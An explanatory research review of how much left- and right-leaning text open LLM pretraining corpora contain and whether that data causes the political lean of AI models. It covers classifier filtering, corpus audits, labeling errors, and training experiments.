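Wettig and colleagues measured how filtering with two quality classifiers affects political text and different kinds of pages. They sorted 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. They then kept the 30 billion tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored highest, and did the same with DCLM's.

| Kind of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu's classifier | After DCLM's classifier |
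|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (topic) | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Essays, editorials and similar nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |

Neither classifier reduced the share of politics, but FineWeb-Edu's reduced the share of text from comment sections and forums, where ordinary people discuss politics, while DCLM's increased it. Each classifier kept 15% of all tokens, so the table implies that FineWeb-Edu's kept about 8% of the text from comment sections and forums and DCLM's kept about 22%. DCLM's positive examples were conversations and informal explanations, which resemble forum posts more than textbooks do. DCLM's classifier also doubled the share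 of transcripts, so it would probably keep more of a podcast's published transcripts than FineWeb-Edu's would.

DCLM's classifier kept only about 6.5% of the text from news articles. Developers who use it may therefore lose more news reporting while gaining political argument from blogs and forums.

These changes might be larger in practice for FineWeb-Edu, because its usual cutoff is stricter than the one in this experiment. Topics and formats were counted separately, so we can't tell how political comments in particular were affected. For example, forums about immigration and forums about gardening are counted together in the second row.

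Filtering improved the models' scores on knowledge tests, but it also made them worse at predicting ordinary web text. On pages set aside from the unfiltered corpus, perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained without a quality classifier, 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 14.0 with DCLM's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

### Could Wikipedia's citations tilt the data?

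A quality classifier might acquire a political preference from the sources that Wikipedia's editors accept. Editors have deprecated some outlets, which means that articles should generally not cite them. These outlets include Breitbart and The Daily Caller on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left. A classifier like LLaMA's, which learns from pages that Wikipedia cites, will have few positive examples from them. If the deprecated outlets share vocabulary that accepted outlets avoid, the classifier could learn to give low scores to other sites that use it.

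The sources that Wikipedia cites have audiences that lean liberal on average. Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, examined citations in English Wikipedia as of May 2020 and could score about 4.9 million of them by the politics of the cited site's Facebook audience. Each score is the average of the followers' politics on a five-point scale from −2 (very liberal) through 0 (moderate) to 2 (very conservative). The mean across citations was −0.51, which is about what an outlet would score if 55% of its followers were liberal or very liberal, 30% moderate and 15% conservative or very conservative.

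The liberal lean in Wikipedia's citations was similar across broad subjects, and differences in the outlets' factual reliability didn't explain it. But outlets with liberal audiences also publish articles that aren't liberal, and much of what Wikipedia cites is routine reporting. If most large English-language outlets have liberal-leaning followers on Facebook, the average score would be negative, meaning liberal, even if editors cited those outlets at random.

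There are also reasons to expect the effect on a classifier to be small. The classifier is trained to tell cited pages from the web as a whole, which is full of shop listings and advertisements. A Breitbart article has much more in common with a Washington Post article than with a page selling furniture. In Lucy and colleagues' test, the classifier trained on Wikipedia's citations put 28% of pages from news and media sites in its top 10%, a higher share than for any other topic. Gururangan and colleagues' result on unreliable news also supports this, although GPT-3's classifier was trained on Wikipedia's own articles, not the pages they cite.

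Corpora made with and without a quality classifier also have a similar political balance. According to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), among documents from a set of left- and right-leaning outlets, the left-leaning outlets supply 84.6% in Dolma 3, which used a quality classifier, and 85.9% in RefinedWeb, which did not. This is weak evidence about Wikipedia's citations, because the two corpora differ in many other ways and Dolma 3's classifier is not the LLaMA kind.

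Apparently nobody has directly tested whether the classifier scores left-wing and right-wing news differently. Such a test would not be hard, because Lucy and colleagues have released their replica of the classifier. A researcher could use the replica to score left-wing and right-wing reports of the same events, from outlets with similar reliability ratings, and compare the results.

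## How much political text do the corpora hold, and which way does it lean?

About one document in twenty in the open pretraining corpora leans left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by roughly two to one. Both figures come from language models that classified samples of the text, sometimes wrongly. Correcting for the errors they made on test articles widens the gap somewhat. But nobody has measured how often the models label ordinary, neutral web pages as left- or right-leaning, and that error could affect the figures more.

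### Sorting a million documents

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the training data of the open model families Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. (The first version, from September 2025, covered OLMo 2 instead of Olmo 3.) They chose models that don't share training datasets, although Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb both come largely from Common Crawl.

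The corpora are too large to classify in full, so the researchers drew random samples using a method called reservoir sampling. For Dolma 3, a program kept the first 500,000 documents it read, then gave each later document a chance to replace one in the sample. That chance was one in two for the millionth document and one in 2,000 for the billionth. By the end, every document was equally likely to be in the sample. The researchers left out the code and mathematics sections of each corpus and removed text that wasn't in English, so the percentages describe the remaining English prose.

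Two mid-sized open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labeled each document left, right or neutral. If one model chose a side and the other chose neutral, the document was labeled with that side. If they chose opposite sides, it got Gemma's label. This rule catches more slanted documents than requiring both models to agree, but it also lets in more mistakes.

| Dataset | Documents | Left | Right | Left per right |
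|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers (post-training) | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference data (post-training) | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of the documents in the four pretraining corpora lean left or right. If Dolma 3's rates hold for all of its 3.15 billion web documents, it contains about 121 million left-leaning documents and 68 million right-leaning ones. A model trained on Dolma 3 is therefore trained on a lot of right-leaning text, though less than left-leaning text.

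The post-training data has less political text but a stronger lean. Some of that text may be polite refusals of offensive requests rather than political argument in the usual sense, since the typical words of common topics in the example answers include "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respectful". A classifier could easily label these refusals as progressive.

### What counts as political text

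Ceron and colleagues' 5.4% is lower than the 7.9% of tokens that Wettig and colleagues assigned to politics in their Common Crawl corpus, but the two figures measure different things. Wettig and colleagues gave each page one main topic, so their figure includes neutral election reports and would leave out a sermon against abortion, which belongs under religion. Ceron and colleagues would count the sermon but not the election reports. They also counted documents instead of tokens, so a long essay and a short post have equal weight.

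The share of politics in a corpus also depends on which tests the developer wants a model to do well on. Wettig and colleagues' best mixture of topics for MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, contained 9.6% politics, while their best mixture for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, contained 5.5%.

Such choices might also affect the balance between left and right. Topic mixing of the kind Ettinger and colleagues used for Dolma 3 shouldn't by itself tilt the political pages toward either side, but much right-leaning text is about religion, and mixing can change religion's share of the corpus. Wettig and colleagues' best mixture for the two tests together cut religion from 4.8% to 3.2% of the corpus and raised politics to 9.1%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier instead raised religion to 8.1%.

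### Subjects and positions on each side

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents mostly discuss the same subjects. Ceron and colleagues took up to 3,000 documents of each leaning from each dataset, grouped them into 60 topics, and listed the 20 most frequent topics on each side. In Dolma 3, the two lists had 16 topics in common, including Trump and elections, Israel, climate change, and guns and policing. These were the others:

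- Only on the left's list: LGBTQ people and race; energy, income and housing; gender stereotypes; racism and social media
- Only on the right's list: internet regulation; markets and prices; taxes and Congress; Christianity

Ceron and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. They calculated a stance score for each policy:

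S = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

A score of 1 means that every document that takes a position on the policy supports it, and −1 means that they all oppose it. The table gives the document counts for RefinedWeb and The Pile and the scores calculated from them.

| Policy | RefinedWeb: for / against | Score | The Pile: for / against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 839 / 217 | 0.59 | 1,061 / 313 | 0.54 |
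| Civil rights, gender equality and LGBTQ rights | 2,044 / 641 | 0.52 | 2,697 / 887 | 0.51 |
| More social welfare | 658 / 310 | 0.36 | 971 / 447 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 / 307 | 0.21 | 792 / 559 | 0.17 |
| Limits on immigration | 234 / 280 | −0.09 | 459 / 533 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | 705 / 919 | −0.13 | 1,140 / 1,568 | −0.16 |
| Spending restraint | 287 / 689 | −0.41 | 378 / 1,046 | −0.47 |
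| Free markets and deregulation | 397 / 1,153 | −0.49 | 611 / 1,680 | −0.47 |

The lean varies widely by policy. Documents for and against immigration limits are almost equally common, while documents supporting environmental protection outnumber those opposing it by more than three to one. Civil rights and equality are the subject of by far the most documents, so they strongly affect any overall count of left and right.

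Some of these judgments are difficult even for people. Two annotators labeled 200 documents from Dolma, and Ceron and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for spending restraint.

### What similar corpora can and can't reveal about filtering

The stance scores of the four pretraining corpora are strongly correlated across the eight policies, with pairwise correlations ranging from 0.93 to nearly 1 and averaging 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that different ways of filtering and selecting text do not greatly change its political content. This conclusion is reasonable for the overall pattern of positions, since RefinedWeb, which used no quality classifier, and Dolma 3, which did, correlate at 0.956.

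But a correlation doesn't measure differences in level. If every score in one corpus were 0.2 lower than in another, the correlation would still be 1. The Pile's scores do differ significantly from Dolma 3's on five of the eight policies, and RefinedWeb's on four. The ratio of left to right falls from 2.55 in The Pile to 1.77 in Dolma 3, far more than sampling error could explain.

All four corpora had also undergone some selection before Ceron and colleagues sampled them. If every developer's filters removed the same kind of forum, the corpora would resemble one another, and none would contain that kind of forum. To measure the effect of filtering, researchers would have to classify the same pages before and after each filter.

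### How wrong are the labels?

Ceron and colleagues tested their two-model classifier on 2,923 articles from popular US news outlets, which people had labeled individually. Of the articles the classifier labeled left-leaning, 83% were left-leaning (a precision of 0.83), and it found 59% of all the left-leaning articles (a recall of 0.59). For right-leaning articles, precision was 0.80 and recall was 0.75.

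The classifier therefore missed more of the left-leaning articles. If it made the same errors on Dolma 3, we could estimate the true number of documents on each side by multiplying the number of labels by precision, to remove the false ones, and dividing by recall, to add back the missed ones:

- Left: 18,196 × 0.83 / 0.59 ≈ 25,600
- Right: 10,260 × 0.80 / 0.75 ≈ 10,900

The ratio would then be about 2.3 instead of 1.77. In a smaller test on the 200 annotated Dolma documents, precision was 0.97 for the left and 0.85 for the right, and recall was 0.81 and 0.89. Those figures give a ratio of about 2.2.

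This correction assumes that precision is the same in the corpus as in the test, which is doubtful. About 61% of the test articles leaned left or right, compared with perhaps 5% of the documents in a corpus. Suppose a classifier finds 65% of slanted documents and wrongly labels 2% of neutral ones as slanted (both rates are invented). The table applies these rates to 10,000 test articles and 10,000 corpus documents.

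| | News test | Web corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted documents | 6,100 | 500 |
| Slanted documents found | 3,965 | 325 |
| Neutral documents | 3,900 | 9,500 |
| Neutral documents wrongly given a side | 78 | 190 |
| Precision | 98% | 63% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but its precision falls because the corpus contains many more neutral documents that it can mislabel. In the example, it assigns a political side to 5.15% of the corpus. That is close to the share in the real audit, so the audit's totals can't rule out errors on this scale.

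The classifier's error rate on neutral web pages is unknown. It was 14% on neutral news articles but must be much lower on web pages, since the classifier labeled only 6.0% of all Dolma 3 documents as left or right. A page of song lyrics, for example, is easier to recognize as neutral than a report about Congress. The 200 Dolma documents don't establish the rate, because Ceron and colleagues chose them for their closeness to policy statements, and at least 145 of them leaned left or right.

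False labels would change the ratio only if they made up different shares of the left and right labels. Suppose that 9,000 of the 28,456 labels in Dolma 3 belong to neutral documents. If about a third of the labels on each side were false, the ratio would stay about the same. If 4,500 on each side were false, the ratio of left to right among the remaining labels would rise to 2.4. If all 9,000 were left labels, the right would have a slight majority. That last case is unlikely, because the classifier gave about 140 false left labels and 120 false right ones on the news articles. But its errors may differ on web pages, and if it tends to mislabel nonprofit or university language as left-leaning, correcting those errors could remove a good part of the left's lead.

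*An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) shows how such errors happen. It had three older models label articles from The Guardian. Two of them labeled an item titled "A Russian Sami smokes some fish" as "left", and the third labeled it "center". The models may have responded to the subject, an indigenous minority, or to The Guardian's style.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found that naming the party behind a political statement changed how models judged the statement. Only the names of extreme parties had swayed people in an earlier experiment, but the names of center-left and center-right parties swayed the models too. A model might therefore label a web page as left-leaning because it quotes Democrats at length, even if the page's author disagrees with them.

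Classifiers can also miss right-leaning text. *BiasLab* (2025), a dataset of news articles with human ratings of slant, notes that readers' own politics affect the slant they perceive. It compared these ratings with labels from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and found that subtly right-leaning articles were especially easy to misclassify. On news, Ceron and colleagues' classifier instead missed more of the left-leaning text. The direction of error seems to depend on the models and the articles, so a correction from one study won't necessarily work for another.

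Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 documents classified as neutral, from both pretraining and post-training data, by topic. The largest topics were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic. About 2% of the documents fell under "Government and Elections", and some of those may be slanted documents that the classifier missed.

A modest amount of human checking would remove much of the doubt. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines cheap model labels with a small number of human ones. Its method scores left-leaning articles 0, centrist ones ½ and right-leaning ones 1, then estimates the average for a collection. In a test on 8,296 news articles with a true average of 0.52, the method needed 1,032 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range 0.06 wide, compared with 1,342 for an older method.

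This would reveal little if applied to all of Dolma 3, because the neutral documents pull the average to about 0.49. It would work much better on the 28,456 documents labeled left or right. If those labels are right, their average is 0.36, and a range 0.06 wide would clearly separate that from an even split. About a thousand human judgments could therefore show whether the left's lead among these documents is real, but not how many slanted documents the classifier missed on each side.

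### A check by news outlet

Ceron and colleagues also checked their results by counting the documents that came from known news outlets, which didn't require classifying any documents. Of the documents from the 94 outlets on their list, left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in Dolma 3 and 79.9% in Dolmino 3.

These percentages are less striking than they look, because the list has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, the left's share would have been 78.7%. In Dolma 3, the average left-leaning outlet supplied about 1.5 times as many documents as the average right-leaning one:

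(84.6 / 74) / (15.4 / 20) ≈ 1.5

The same calculation gives 1.6 for RefinedWeb and 1.1 for Dolmino 3. An earlier version of the study made this adjustment by weighting the outlets, which gave the left a share of between 59% and 65% in the three corpora it covered. Applying the same weights to the newer figures gives 62% for RefinedWeb, 60% for Dolma 3 and 52% for Dolmino 3.

The unadjusted figure describes the balance of text a model is trained on. The list consists of the most visited US news outlets, so if most of them lean left, the model is trained on more text from left-leaning outlets. The adjusted figure is better for judging whether crawling and filtering favor one side, because it compares the two sides outlet for outlet. By that measure, the left has a moderate advantage in two corpora and almost none in the third.

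The outlet check supports the direction of the main finding, but neither version of it establishes how much of the text itself leans left. The study called an outlet left-leaning if people had labeled more of its articles left than right, even by a small margin. Of the 4,434 labeled articles from these outlets, 60% were neutral and only 26% leaned left. *BiasLab* criticizes outlet labels because they can't capture the slant of a single article. The listed outlets also supply only about 1% of the documents in RefinedWeb and slightly less in Dolma 3, while the classifier's results cover the whole sample.

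### Social and economic issues in C4

In a second audit, *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), researchers in South Korea studied what C4 contains on 15 politically sensitive topics. To avoid relying on a single perspective, they had a language model judge the text as several personas, invented people whose outlook the model adopts. Personas played by one model may still share its mistakes.

The researchers found strong progressive leanings on social and cultural topics such as gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights. Economic topics were close to balanced. They tested this balance with an equivalence test, which is used to determine whether the data show that any difference is smaller than a chosen limit. An ordinary statistical test would not be enough, because it can fail to find a difference just because the sample is small. They also corrected for the number of tests, because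 with 15 independent topics and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding would be 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

Ceron and colleagues likewise found a clear lean on civil rights and gender equality. Since the two audits used different corpora and classifiers, this is probably the most reliable finding about which way the corpora lean. But the wording of a topic may exaggerate the lean. People who oppose abortion rarely write about "abortion rights", so a search for that phrase would find more supporters than a search for "unborn child".

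The audits disagree on economics. In RefinedWeb and The Pile, documents opposing free markets and deregulation outnumbered supporting ones by nearly three to one. Part of the disagreement may come from Ceron and colleagues' broad category, in which an article attacking a company's prices could count as opposition to free markets. The selection of documents may also matter, because they judged positions in documents that their classifier had already labeled left or right, which would leave out many balanced articles about taxes or trade. C4 is also older than RefinedWeb and The Pile's later competitors, and its word list removed a fifth of its tokens. Running both methods on the same pages would show which reason matters most.

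### Why open partisan sites and a left lean are compatible

Left-leaning documents are more common than right-leaning ones, even though right-leaning outlets rarely block AI crawlers and their share of FineWeb has grown. The main reason is that most documents don't come from partisan outlets. The invented corpus in this table contains equal amounts of text from left-wing and right-wing outlets, and it still leans left.

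| Source | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing outlets | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Right-wing outlets | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Neutral outlets | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| All other sites | 9,600 | 300 | 170 |
| Total | 10,000 | 360 | 220 |

Here the overall ratio is 1.6, and almost all of the left's lead comes from sites that aren't news outlets, such as blogs, universities, charities and churches. An audit could correctly find a perfect balance if it counted by outlet, or a clear left lean if it counted by document. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also counted tokens, which would give right-wing outlets a larger share than counting documents if those outlets publish longer pages.

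The audits also differ in whether they measure a level or a change. Suppose a corpus began with two left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and the two groups grew as much as the shares of left-wing and right-wing outlets in FineWeb did between 2020 and 2025 (18.6% and 28.8%). The ratio would fall only to 1.84, because

2 × 1.186 / 1.288 ≈ 1.84

A corpus can therefore move to the right for years and still lean left. Ceron and colleagues' ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents fall from The Pile (2020) through RefinedWeb (2023) to Dolma 3 (2025). This is consistent with such a movement, but the corpora also differ in their sources and filters. The pretraining corpus of OLMo 2 (November 2024) doesn't fit the trend, with 2.75 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, although those labels seem to come from the study's earlier classifier.

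A count of left-leaning and right-leaning text does not measure how much of it is misinformation. Ceron and colleagues' classifier gives the same label to a careful conservative essay and a false story about a Democratic politician. If blocking removed accurate reporting from both sides and inaccurate commentary from both sides replaced it, the data would become less reliable, but the ratio of left to right would not change.

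### Views that don't fit between left and right

A single left-right scale works best for people whose opinions follow the usual American groupings. A libertarian might want lower welfare spending and fewer business regulations, which are right-leaning positions, but also less policing and more immigration, which are left-leaning. A populist might want generous pensions and strict immigration limits. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is a simplification. When they converted policy positions into labels for one test set, they counted opposition to an open foreign policy, which includes trade, as right-leaning. A union newsletter attacking a trade agreement would therefore count as right-leaning on that issue.

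An audit can therefore find plenty of text on both sides without finding much from either of these groups. It might count a libertarian blog's posts as left or right depending on the subject, and the totals would look the same as if a progressive and a conservative had written them. The eight stance scores don't solve this, because each one adds up documents on a single policy. Researchers would have to record which positions appear together in the same document or on the same site.

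Christianity appeared only on the right's list of topics in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and The Pile. But a sermon may contain no political position, and its congregation may vote for either party. Labeling such sermons right-leaning exaggerates the amount of conservative argument, while labeling them neutral leaves out a large body of writing from which a model could learn how religious conservatives think and speak.

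Politics outside the United States fits the scale even less well. In The Pile, a topic about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and his party was among the 20 most frequent for both the left and the right. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on articles from American news outlets and on 200 documents from Dolma, so there is little evidence on how well it classifies Indian politics. A single policy category can also cover different disputes. In the OLMo 2 corpora, documents about an open foreign policy were mostly about subjects like the Middle East, the war in Ukraine and US trade, but a European reader might think first of the European Union.

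These counts have no separate category for centrist text. Ceron and colleagues give centrist arguments and apolitical pages the same neutral label, because even experts find it hard to tell them apart consistently, so an essay defending political compromise is labeled the same way as a recipe. FineWeb's shift away from centrist outlets could therefore continue for years without changing the ratio of left to right.

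## Does the political mix of the data cause the lean of the models?

The political mix of the data probably causes part of the lean. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the open corpora, and most AI assistants give left-leaning answers to political questions, but that match doesn't prove that one causes the other. In experiments, both extra pretraining on political text and post-training have changed what models say about politics. No study has measured how much each contributes to the lean of the assistants people use.

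### Meta blames the web, others blame post-training

*The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which Meta published when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, says that all leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics and attributes this to "the types of training data available on the internet." Experts told Axios in *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) that the reality is more complex, but agreed that much of the bias comes from training data. Outsiders couldn't check Meta's explanation because, as Gizmodo pointed out, the company hadn't disclosed Llama's training data.

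Meta also reported that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers about half as often as Llama 3.3, and that it refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7%. These results don't show where the lean came from, because Meta had more than doubled its pretraining data since Llama 3 and rebuilt its post-training, and either change could have reduced the lean.

Bladon and Bent (2026) take the opposing view in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, arguing that developers shape a model's preferences between countries during post-training.

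A model can acquire a political lean without anyone intending it. In *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado suggests that the people who write and rate answers may follow the norms of their culture or workplace, and that the model may generalize from them to political questions. Alternatively, developers may have trained their models on answers from ChatGPT, which leaned left early on. Rozado doubts that this could explain the lean of every assistant.

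The two explanations can also combine. A model might acquire a political lean in pretraining but express it clearly only after post-training has taught it to answer questions. Rozado points out that this could happen even if the post-training were politically neutral. Someone comparing the model before and after post-training would then wrongly attribute the lean to post-training when it came from the data.

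### Corpora and models take similar positions on eight policies

The best evidence that today's models resemble their data comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* Ceron and colleagues scored each corpus on eight policies, then scored the models on the same ones.

For this they used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negation and an inverted version, combined each wording with 12 different instructions, and collected 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model that supported a policy every time would score 1, one that always opposed it would score −1, and one whose answers were split about evenly would score near 0.

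| Model | Training data | Correlation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base model | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after training on example answers | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after training on preferences | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2, base model | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
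| Pythia, base model | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The correlation averages 0.88 across seven pairs, the seventh of which compares the finished Olmo 3 assistant with the preference data. Overall, both the models and the documents leaned toward environmental protection, social welfare and civil rights, and against free-market policies and limits on immigration. Olmo 3 leaned the same way at every stage, starting with the base model.

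Each correlation uses only eight points, one per policy, so the intervals are wide. Pythia's includes zero, partly because so many of its answers were invalid. The statements are also European, while the documents are all in English and much of their politics is American.

A high correlation also doesn't tie a model to its own corpus, because the corpora resemble one another so closely. If a model has a correlation a with one corpus, and that corpus has a correlation b with another, the model's correlation with the second corpus must be at least

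ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Olmo 3's base model has a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, which has a correlation of 0.956 with RefinedWeb. The base model's correlation with RefinedWeb must therefore be at least about 0.76, even though it was trained on Dolma 3. A better test would use the policies on which the corpora differ. Opposition to free-market policies is about twice as strong in RefinedWeb and The Pile as in Dolma 3. If training data determined how strong a model's views are, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which were trained on those two corpora, should show stronger opposition than Olmo 3's base model.

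The correlations also don't show how much post-training adds, because the correlation with the pretraining data would stay the same even if post-training doubled the strength of every position. Ceron and colleagues call their findings "associative rather than causal". Testing whether political text changes a model requires changing the text it is trained on.

### Adding left-wing and right-wing text

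*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. The researchers continued pretraining two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately on each of six small corpora. Three contained left, center or right text from news outlets, and three contained the same from Reddit. To avoid creating hateful models, the researchers first removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful.

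Feng and colleagues measured the result with the Political Compass, an online test of 62 statements that gives an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from liberal to conservative, each between −10 and 10. GPT-2 generated a response to each statement, and a classifier labeled whether the response agreed with it. RoBERTa can only fill in blanks, so the researchers gave it a sentence about the statement with a word missing and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree".

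Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The largest shift highlighted in the paper came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Across the Reddit corpora, RoBERTa's social score changed by 1.60 on average and its economic score by 0.61. For the news corpora, the average changes were 0.64 and 0.90. Neither more partisan text nor more passes through it pushed RoBERTa to the extremes.

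Text written after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 mostly moved the models further from the center than earlier text did. But RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on right-leaning Reddit posts from that period than after training on earlier ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model may have picked up right-wing users' hostility to the economic establishment. If so, predicting the shift on economics from a count of right-leaning documents would have given the wrong direction.

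The added text also affected tasks that didn't involve stating an opinion. Feng and colleagues trained several versions of RoBERTa on the same labeled examples to detect hate speech. The table gives each version's scores, out of 100, on hate speech against four groups.

| Text added in pretraining | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 86.2 |
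| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

The versions trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting it against white people. The gaps are no more than about two points, and the pattern doesn't hold for every group. For example, the version trained on right-leaning Reddit was the worst at detecting hate speech against men.

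Misinformation detectors built in the same way from left-leaning text caught more false claims from right-leaning outlets and fewer from left-leaning ones such as CNN. Detectors based on right-leaning text showed the reverse pattern. Accuracy, averaged over true and false items, was 88.6% with left-leaning news and 86.5% with right-leaning. Combining versions with different leanings raised it to 90.9%, higher than any single version.

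The experiment shows cause and effect, but it probably exaggerates how much influence a similar amount of text would have in an ordinary corpus. The models trained on the partisan text last, so no later text diluted its effect. In a normal pretraining run, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other pages.

### Chinese state media in an open corpus

A larger series of experiments concerns the Chinese government. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and another 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, for long stretches of the same wording.

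They found matches in 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, since other sites had copied the text, so a developer who blocked state media sites would miss most of the matches.

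To measure the effect on a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other news from state-controlled media covering similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then went through the same post-training in English. An OpenAI model compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 given only the post-training.

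After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two corpora also made answers more favorable, but by less, so more Chinese text alone can't explain the effect of the scripted news. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the model without the extra text said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it said China was a democracy, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still called China autocratic.

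This is strong evidence that pretraining text can cause a political lean, and that the lean can survive post-training. But the post-training was light and had no political aim, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lean would survive a commercial developer's much longer post-training. As in the earlier experiment, the model was also trained on the political text after all its other pretraining text. Waight and colleagues point this out, and describe the result as a plausible mechanism rather than a simulation of commercial training.

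The researchers looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models by asking questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without being told which language each had come from. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favorable to the country's government 75% of the time. For other questions, they picked the Chinese answer 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

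A similar pattern appeared across 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more favorable the models' answers about it were in its own language compared with English. Countries without a free press differ from others in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the Llama experiment. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the commercial tests with newer models.

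The results may not carry over fully to partisan media in the United States. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mostly in one country. An American party may repeat its slogans just as often, but the English training data also contains the other party's slogans and billions of pages from other sources.

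### The same models before and after post-training

If post-training causes a model's political lean, the lean should appear or grow during post-training. Bladon and Bent tested this with seven pairs of models from companies in the United States, France and China. Each pair was a base model and its post-trained version.

They described a conflict between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military plane, and asked the models which had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, swapped the countries' roles, and reversed the order of the names. The main analysis uses the 31 of 79 scenarios in which most models' preferences stayed consistent when they reversed the question.

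The score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the model's answer favors a given country. A score of 0 is neutral, and 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in the country's favor. The table gives the English-language scores for China of the four models made by Chinese companies.

| Model | Base model | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
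| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen went from roughly neutral to favoring China by odds of about 18 to 1. It also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, so memorized facts about China can't fully explain the preference. The three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04.

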